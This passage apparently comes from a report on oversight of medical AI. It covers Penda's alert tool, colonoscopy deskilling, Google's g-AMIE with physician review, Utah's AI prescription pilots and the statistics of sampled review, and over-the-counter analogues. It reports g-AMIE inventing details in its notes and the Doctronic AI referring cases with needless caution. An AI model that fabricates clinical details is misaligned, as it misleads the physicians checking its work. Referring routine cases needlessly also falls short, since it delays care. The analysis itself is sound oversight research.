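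Some officers in the group without the tool may also have used AI Consult before the trial and learned from it, since Penda had offered the earlier version since 2024 and the trial began four days after the first study ended. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents officers saved on antibiotics in the trial. Staff time could matter more. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, and most of the extra time came in visits where the model ran many checks. At that pace, each officer would see about a fifth fewer patients a day. In the trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may be avoidable.

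### When officers left the warning red

Penda's results also depended on whether officers acted on the alerts. During the first study, the model ran silently for officers without the tool, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers, appointed respected colleagues to promote it and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

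The reduction in errors grew at the same time. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors, differences small enough to be due to chance. Later, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Penda was also still adjusting the prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But evaluators who only installed the software would probably have concluded that it barely worked. The officers who ignored the most alerts slipped back towards the end, despite the coaching.

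In the trial, the expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. It then judged what the officers had done with each one:

| Officer's response | Alerts | Response the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed in part | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 |

In the panel's view, officers therefore rejected about a fifth of the alerts outright without good reason, about twice the wrongful override rate of the physicians in Chanda's experiment. Prescribers were right to dismiss many of the drug warnings, but the officers' rejections suggest that making alerts more accurate is not enough to get clinicians to follow them. The panel may have judged some officers too harshly, since a written record may not show that the pharmacy had run out of a drug. In Penda's staff survey, officers asked for advice that took better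 account of which medicines were available locally.

Two patients died during the first study after the model produced alerts that did not change their care. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by an officer without the tool. The model, running without showing the officer its output, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen by an officer with the tool. The model recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts, which did not yet display reliably. They judged both deaths potentially preventable if the officers had seen the alerts and acted on them. They found no case in which the model's advice caused harm, though in three cases it failed to suggest a safer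 alternative. The later trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What happens to skill when the software is switched off

Working with AI for months may also change how well clinicians perform without it. Researchers use the term "deskilling" for a loss of ability caused by relying on automation. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

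Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% (of 648) in the three months after. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight percentage points while it was on, so a six-point loss on the other days would cancel much of the gain.

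The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, and it lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the drop. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more were men, which raises it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

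Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In an interview for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique describes the problem as doctors becoming less vigilant once the AI is off. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth might search less carefully without it, but still recognise an adenoma just as well. In that case reminders or feedback might help, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

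A Norwegian follow-up found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last figure was no better or worse than their rate before AI.

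This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The study included only six experienced doctors, so its data are compatible with a drop of about five points. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they had less reason to rely on it. They also stopped using it altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching back and forth, which may make it harder to stay alert on the days without it.

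Some evidence suggests that AI can teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI performed better later, though their study included only six doctors. At Penda, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and did not fall among the others. Officers with the tool were apparently learning to avoid mistakes before the model flagged them, or at least to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. AI Consult gives feedback after the officer has made a decision, whereas the colonoscopy system points out growths while the doctor is still looking. Feedback on one's own attempt may preserve skill better than help that makes the attempt unnecessary, but none of these studies compared the two designs.

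### Keeping reviewers able to review

Loss of skill would especially damage a safeguard that relies on the reviewer's own judgement. Chanda's physicians caught no errors on questions they had got wrong themselves, so a doctor whose unaided judgement gets worse will probably catch fewer of a model's errors, even if they check every answer carefully. The detection rate in Poland fell by about a fifth. If the doctor's catch rate in the worked example fell in the same proportion, from 65% to 51%, the harm at a 5% error rate would rise from 46 to about 53 per 1,000 people. Finding polyps is a different task from reviewing advice, so this calculation only illustrates how much such a loss would matter.

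A hospital that relies on reviewers could test for this decline. An easy way is to use a silent mode like Penda's, running the model on a sample of visits, hiding its output from the clinician and comparing it with the clinician's decisions afterwards. Regular work without AI would also give clinicians practice, but the patients seen on those days would go without the tool's help. If AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points, as the earlier trials found, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 100.

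## Approving the AI's work, then reviewing less of it

At Penda, clinicians did the work and a model commented on it. Other companies have the AI handle an interview or prescription renewal, then ask a physician to approve the result. This can save more of the physician's time, especially if the physician later stops reviewing every case.

### From interview to approved message

When Google tested AMIE with real patients in Boston, a physician had to watch every chat live. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, present a version called guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE, in which the physician comes in afterwards. If the runner with the sore calf used it, her case would go through four steps:

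1. g-AMIE interviews her by text, much as AMIE did with the patients in Boston.
2. A second AI agent checks each reply before she sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her. If she asks whether she has a clot, g-AMIE replies that it can't discuss specific possibilities.
3. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note with an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to her.
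4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, makes edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

She learns nothing about the likely cause until the fourth step. This protects her from a wrong diagnosis by the AI, but if she has a clot, she isn't warned until a physician opens her case.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 invented scenarios. The actors went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

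| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Ranked the right diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, compared with 40% to 52% for the human groups. But Google designed this way of working for an AI. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient, and nobody had trained these clinicians to hold back. The trial therefore shows that g-AMIE is good at this particular job, and says much less about how it compares with clinicians who work as they normally do.

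Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier Google study spent on a full text consultation. At that rate, a physician could handle about two-thirds more patients. The saving is uncertain because the estimate comes from comparing two separate studies, and typed consultations may be slower than spoken ones. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that reviewers found the work mentally demanding. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', so they took slightly longer to review.

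### What the reviewers' edits changed

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important change. They often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes and corrected details it had made up or got wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer can find such a mistake only by checking the note against the transcript, which takes up some of the time the system is meant to save.

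The independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. The raters also judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 26 of the 60 g-AMIE cases.

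This pattern is expected when the draft is already good. Vedadi and colleagues note that regression to the mean could explain part of it, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than better. They also suspect that reviewers sometimes wrote for the next doctor or for billing, while raters were thinking only about the patient.

Diagnosis is also only one part of the work. Edits to g-AMIE's plans worsened the choice of tests but improved the follow-up advice. The physicians declined to send four of g-AMIE's 60 messages. Stopping a message may be the most valuable thing a reviewer does, because it can prevent a serious error even if the average edit achieves nothing. Sixty scenarios are too few to measure how often reviewers prevent serious errors this way.

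A study with real patients would be a better test. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google would run a randomised study with Included Health, an American health care provider. The study would recruit patients across the country and compare the AI with standard practice, but it then still needed approval from an ethics board.

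### Watching messages after they have gone out

g-AMIE keeps its conclusions from the patient until a physician approves them. A chatbot that holds a real conversation can't easily do that, because the patient expects an answer within seconds. Two services that Vedadi and colleagues describe let the AI reply first and have people check soon afterwards.

In the trial of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, staff monitored messages after the chatbot sent them, and a clinician could take over a conversation within minutes. Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health company Alan, has stricter oversight. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the chat. When the chat ends, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, and patients choose whether to use it.

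A 15-minute delay matters more when the patient can act on a mistake quickly and when the mistake is hard to undo. If Mo told the runner to rest her leg, a doctor could correct that before it did much harm. A bad reply to someone who is thinking about suicide might do harm before a doctor reads it. This kind of supervision is also expensive because a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is typing, so Vedadi and colleagues consider it hard to expand.

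### Utah's first 250 patients

Utah is trying to find out when a physician can stop checking every case. A state office can suspend some state rules for companies testing AI, including rules on who may prescribe. Under one of the office's agreements with these companies, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new medical events and whether the drug is working. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

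Accounts differ on how long physicians must approve each renewal in advance. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* refers to the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, instead refers to the first 250 patients in the whole programme. It sets out three phases:

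- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require more than 2,000 advance reviews. The actual rule requires only 250 patients across all 191 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and all the drugs were equally popular, about 50 drugs would not come up in the first phase. The number of missed drugs could well be higher because real requests concentrate on common drugs, though patients who renew several prescriptions would reduce it.

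The list includes blood thinners, ibuprofen and combined contraceptive pills. Suppose the runner asks to renew her pill while her calf is still swollen. She should mention the swelling when the system asks about new symptoms, and the system should then pass her to a physician. If she has decided the swelling is from a strain, she may answer that nothing has changed.

### Where the doctors and the AI disagreed

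Utah has published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give the following picture:

| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal is appropriate | 655 |
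| Renew | More information needed first | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Right to pass it on | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all requests. In these cases, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. This objection is milder than calling the renewal wrong, although for some drugs the missing test shows whether the dose is still safe. In a status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disagreements so far as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

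A second physician then looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it, up from 91% with one reviewer. The second physician evidently thought about two-thirds of the first one's objections were unnecessary. If that was right, much of what review added was delay. But in about 22 of every 1,000 requests, both physicians wanted more information, and in the second phase those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

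The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the first physician had approved a bad renewal, it would have counted as a success in both figures.

The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the runner told the AI that nothing had changed, her reviewer would see a healthy 34-year-old with no new symptoms and would probably approve. That approval would show that the AI reasoned sensibly from the answers it had, but not that it asked the right questions.

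Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's work. They may have been honest, but the company can move to a cheaper phase sooner if its physicians agree with its product. The state has since started an independent review. Nolla Health's new Utah pilot has a similar weakness, since the company's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

The Doctronic agreement tracks how often physicians agree with the AI but doesn't set a minimum rate. Utah was stricter with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both be too low to meet those requirements.

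A numerical standard makes it harder to approve a weak product, but this one has a flaw. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only nine renewals in ten, an AI can't reach 98% agreement unless its reviewers start deferring to it. Reviewers may disagree less about Legion's short list of drugs, so the standard could be achievable there. Even so, a lax reviewer helps a company pass as much as a good model does. Mixing some renewals known to be unsafe with the real requests would distinguish the two.

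### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose still suits the patient. Without those checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

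The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI covers the same points a physician would. The letter also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's data.

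The reply is a good argument against suspending the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's larger worry about what happens when advance review ends. In April, the state's main safeguard was advance review, which the pilot is meant to remove. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also wrote to the board calling for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

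The board's case also has a weakness, because it describes how a renewal ought to work, whereas Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is common in Utah, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than current practice even if it makes mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered in May whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information doctors normally have when they renew. The state's slides list better use of health records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot. Reviewing a sample of Utah doctors' ordinary renewals in the same way as the AI's would show which side is closer to the truth.

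Relations have since improved, and the state and the board have set up a joint working group. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, so the pilot has been less autonomous than many descriptions of it suggest.

### What a clean record proves

Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. It covers acne treatments that adults apply to the skin and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

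Suppose the reviewers find no harmful errors in the first stage. If the AI makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error. In the experiments by Chanda and Biro, physicians caught only about a third of a model's errors. If Utah's reviewers also caught only a third, the limit would be three times as high.

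| Cases without a harmful error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic, second phase) | 0.3% | 0.9% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But either a very safe system or a moderately dangerous one could produce a clean record. An AI that harmed one patient in 50 would have a 13% chance of making no harmful errors in Nolla's first 100 patients. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean cases, even if reviewers caught every harmful error.

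How much this matters depends on the drug. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritation that clears up when the patient stops using it, so a small first stage may be reasonable for Nolla. A blood thinner at the wrong dose can kill, yet Doctronic's agreement counts patients on blood thinners and patients on vitamin supplements toward the same 250. A clean record made up mostly of blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence that the AI handles blood thinners safely, so Utah could reasonably require a separate count for the most dangerous drugs.

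A clean record also applies only to the system that produced it. After the early results, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since the AI had often been too cautious. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list. Both changes could help patients, but a less cautious system would approve cases that the old one had passed to a physician, and the earlier reviews contain no evidence about how the new system handles those cases. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, calls this risk "scope creep". Restarting the count after a major change would address the risk but take more physician time.

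### How much a small sample can find

Reviewing only a sample of cases is a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose Nolla's physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, a number chosen only for illustration, and the AI makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 200 cases. The chance that a week's sample includes the mistake is 1 − (199/200)²⁰, or slightly under 10%. The physicians would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they recognised it only one time in three, they would need about 90 weeks, which is longer than the one-year pilot.

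In Doctronic's third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals instead of a fixed number, so the sample grows with the number of patients. With 10,000 renewals a month, they would read 500 to 1,000 and would almost certainly come across a fault that occurs once in 200 cases. But many patients would have received a faulty renewal by then. When physicians check 10% of renewals, an average of ten harmful ones go out by the time one is sampled, including that one. At 5%, the average is 20. These averages are the same whether the fault is common or rare, and they triple if reviewers recognise only a third of the faults they see.

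There are other safeguards besides the sample. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a physician, patients can ask for a human at any point, and Doctronic uses other software to screen every conversation. Some of these checks cover every case, so they are better suited than the sample to catching a rare fault. But a pharmacist who receives the runner's renewal sees that the runner has taken this contraceptive pill for years, and has no more reason than the AI to ask about her leg.

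Random samples are more useful for estimating how often the AI goes wrong than for protecting individual patients. Physicians would protect patients better by spending the same hours on the cases most likely to cause serious harm, such as every blood thinner renewal, and keeping a smaller random sample to check that the supposedly safe cases are safe.

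## Medical products sold without a prescription: what replaced the professional

Utah is taking physicians out of prescription renewals in stages. Some other medical products are already sold without a professional involved in the purchase, or may be soon. Each needed something else to do the professional's job, and studies of four of them show how well the substitutes worked.

### Defibrillators that refuse the wrong shock

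When a heart's rhythm becomes chaotic and it stops pumping blood, an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. Traditionally, a trained professional read the rhythm on a monitor and decided whether to give a shock. An automated external defibrillator analyses the rhythm itself, through two pads that the rescuer sticks on the patient's chest, and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. A bystander who mistakes a faint for a cardiac arrest therefore can't easily shock a healthy heart.

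Speed is the main reason to put defibrillators in public places. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of ways to reduce delays, cites a study of people who collapsed in Las Vegas casinos. Of those who got their first shock within three minutes, 74% survived to leave hospital, compared with 49% of those who got it later.

The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, tested defibrillator use by volunteers in 993 places, including shopping centres, hotels and apartment buildings. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Defibrillator Use in Sports* describes how researchers randomly assigned each place to train volunteers either in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alone or in both CPR and defibrillator use. An average of 20 people per site took the training, with a refresher after three to six months and at least one more later. Where volunteers had defibrillators, 30 of 128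 people in cardiac arrest (23%) survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 (14%) elsewhere. The survival rate was about two-thirds higher at the sites with defibrillators.

The trial compared volunteers who had a defibrillator with volunteers who had none. It did not compare them with paramedics, who may well be better at resuscitation but usually take longer than three minutes to arrive. Hardly anyone can get a professional in time, so even a clumsy lay user can do better than waiting. The volunteers had also practised, so the trial is weaker evidence about a passer-by who has never used a defibrillator.

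Most cardiac arrests happen in places that public defibrillators don't reach. *An evaluation of 9-1-1 calls* puts the share in homes at 85%, and only two of the trial's survivors had collapsed in residential complexes. Another study, the Home Automated External Defibrillator Trial, enrolled about 7,000 people who had survived a heart attack and gave half of them a defibrillator to keep at home. Over roughly three years, 6.4% of the people with a defibrillator died, compared with 6.5% of those without one. Families used the device on only 32 patients, and often nobody was there to see the collapse. The researchers recorded no inappropriate shocks, so the safeguard seems to have worked, but having a defibrillator at home made no measurable difference to survival.

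The automatic block can also prevent a shock that the patient needs. *Recognition of Pulseless Ventricular Tachycardia* (Teragawa et al., 2023) describes a 65-year-old patient in a Hiroshima hospital who needed a shock, but the defibrillator's first analysis found that he didn't. The second analysis allowed a shock, and it worked. A doctor with a manual defibrillator could have overruled the first result, but a bystander with an automated one has to wait for the next analysis.

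### Hearing aids that people fit themselves

An audiologist fits a hearing aid by measuring which sounds the patient can hear in a soundproof booth, programming the aid to match, and checking the sound level inside the ear. Since October 2022, American adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids without this fitting. A self-fitting aid plays tones into the wearer's ear, and an app uses their responses to set the amplification.

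De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, gave the same model of hearing aid to 64 adults in South Africa. Audiologists fitted the aids for half of them, and the other half got the aid in its retail box with no help. After two weeks, the self-fitting group reported more benefit. After six weeks, when both groups had been able to ask for adjustments, they did not differ meaningfully in the benefit they reported or in how well they understood speech against background noise.

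A larger American trial by Humes and colleagues randomly assigned 584 people to an audiologist or to one of two ways of fitting the aids themselves. According to *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, both self-fitting methods were "noninferior" after six weeks and after six months, meaning any disadvantage was smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance. De Sousa's group also found that its result held after eight months, but by then only 44 of the 64 participants were still responding. If people who had stopped using their aids were less likely to reply, the eight-month results would look better than they should.

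Pooling the trials gives a less certain answer. Albazee, Alismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, combined seven trials with 1,092 participants and found almost no average difference in the benefit users reported. But the plausible range ran from a moderate advantage for audiologists to an equally large one for self-fitting, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. When they left out De Sousa's trial, people with audiologist-fitted aids were more satisfied and used them more. This may mean that only some self-fitting products are good substitutes for an audiologist.

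These trials also tested only part of what an audiologist does. De Sousa and colleagues first gave everyone a full hearing test and excluded people with severe hearing loss or signs of ear disease. A customer in a shop has to judge alone whether their hearing loss is mild and whether anything else is wrong with the ear. The evidence for replacing the audiologist is therefore much stronger for fitting than for diagnosis.

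People who wear hearing aids can hear whether they work and can adjust or return them, but patients often can't check medical advice this way. Even with hearing aids, Albazee and colleagues warn that users may rarely ask for help because they don't recognise a problem or don't know whom to ask. A company that counted complaints about its health chatbot would face the same difficulty, since a patient whose clot the chatbot missed may not know the advice was wrong.

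### A questionnaire that decides who may buy a statin

Statins lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Someone who takes one can't feel whether it is working or whether they needed it. A doctor decides whether to prescribe one by estimating the patient's risk from their age, cholesterol, blood pressure and medical history, then checking for other illnesses and medicines that would make the drug unsafe.

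A company that wants to sell such a drug without a prescription in the United States has to show the FDA that buyers can manage without the doctor. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript* (2026), the record of a meeting held with the FDA in April, sets out what the agency looks for. The drug needs a wide gap between the dose that works and the dose that harms, and little potential for misuse. Consumers must be able to recognise the condition and manage it themselves. Companies often have to run one or more of these studies:

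- A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label.
- A self-selection study tests whether people can tell if the drug is right for them, given their own illnesses and medicines.
- An actual-use study lets people buy the drug and take it, and records what they do.

Companies have tried five times to make a statin available without a prescription, and each attempt failed, mainly because people had trouble judging whether they should take it. AstraZeneca, which makes the statin rosuvastatin, then built a web app that makes this judgement for them. Users enter their medical history, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the app calculates their risk and determines whether they should use the drug, avoid it or ask a doctor. Anyone who doesn't know their cholesterol level has to find out before continuing. Users answer a shorter set of questions before every reorder.

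The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) summarises TACTiC, a trial of this system funded by AstraZeneca. In the trial, 1,196 people bought a low dose of rosuvastatin through the app and took it for up to six months. A clinician who hadn't seen the app's answer interviewed each of them and agreed with it in 90.7% of cases. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5%, and nobody had a serious reaction to the drug.

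The 90.7% covers only people who entered the trial after getting past the app, either because it cleared them or because they confirmed that they had asked a doctor. The clinicians disagreed with the app about roughly 111 of them. Because the figure leaves out everyone the app turned away, it can't show what share of unsuitable buyers the app stopped or how many suitable ones it refused, which are the equivalents of a reviewer's catch rate and wrongful override rate. The interviews may also have missed some of the same problems as the app, since a person who forgets a medicine when filling in a form may forget it again when a clinician asks.

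Only about 4% of the participants had limited literacy, although the average American adult reads at a fifth- to eighth-grade level. In an earlier study of the app, 83 of the 500 participants had limited literacy. However, Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* notes that that study wasn't a robust test of whether the app identifies the people most likely to benefit.

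The FDA's 2024 rule, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if it adds a step that ensures buyers choose or use the drug appropriately without a health professional. The step could be a questionnaire or a video followed by questions. The company first has to show that a label alone isn't enough. It can keep selling the same drug on prescription, so someone who can't complete the step can still go to a doctor.

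The rule took effect on 27 May 2025. A consultant quoted by Hayes (2025) in *Convergence* expected AstraZeneca to be the first to apply. By March 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug this way, according to *Pros and cons of FDA's push for nonprescription drugs*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Congress has told the agency to publish guidance by May 2027, including on how companies can use apps and decision aids in their applications.

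Nobody has settled how accurate such a questionnaire must be. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's discussion guide for the April meeting, *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026), included questions for participants about what threshold would be appropriate and whether it should vary between products. It probably should vary, because the same error rate can do more harm with some drugs than with others. If one in ten buyers takes a low-dose statin without needing it, most of those who didn't need it will only waste some money, but that error rate for a blood thinner could cause deaths.

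According to MedBen, Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, criticised the agency's requirement for studies showing that people can read a drug's instructions and take it correctly. "It's just not common sense", he said in April 2026. His complaint is fair for another version of a familiar painkiller, but the five failed statin applications suggest that for some drugs the studies detect a real problem.

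### Genetic tests and the data behind the report

Patients used to get genetic tests through a doctor or genetic counsellor, who judged whether a test was worthwhile, sent the sample to a clinical laboratory and explained the result. Companies such as 23andMe began selling tests directly to the public, with customers posting a saliva sample. In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports because the company hadn't shown that they were accurate. The agency was particularly concerned about BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A wrong result could lead a woman to have her breasts removed unnecessarily or to skip screening she needed.

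23andMe returned with narrower reports. The FDA authorised a carrier test for one rare disease, Bloom syndrome, in 2015, reports on the risk of ten conditions in 2017, and a report on three BRCA variants in 2018. The company had to provide evidence that the results were accurate and that ordinary people could understand the reports. However, the BRCA report's narrow scope created a new risk of misunderstanding, because more than 1,000 other harmful BRCA variants were known by then. A woman could test negative for the three and still carry one of the others.

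The FDA's authorisation covers the report, but many companies also let customers download their raw data, which contains many more readings than the report uses. *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* explains that many companies carefully validate the variants they report but not the thousands of other rare variants in the raw data. It cites a study in which 89% of customers had downloaded their raw data, and 94% of those had used at least one outside service to interpret it.

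Tests for rare variants produce many false alarms for the same reason that a reviewer's overrides are less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a harmful variant, and a test finds every carrier but also wrongly reports the variant in one of every 1,000 other people. Among a million customers, it would identify 100 carriers and wrongly flag about 1,000 non-carriers. More than nine in ten positive results would be wrong, even though the test is right for 99.9% of customers.

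Clinical laboratories have found many such errors. In *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018) examined 49 samples sent to their laboratory to confirm a variant from a consumer test's raw data, and 40% of the variants weren't there. People had sent these samples for checking after a worrying result, so 40% isn't the error rate for all consumer tests. *Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk* describes interviews with 30 test-takers. Three had received a negative result from 23andMe and then a positive one after uploading their raw data to another service, and all three positives proved false.

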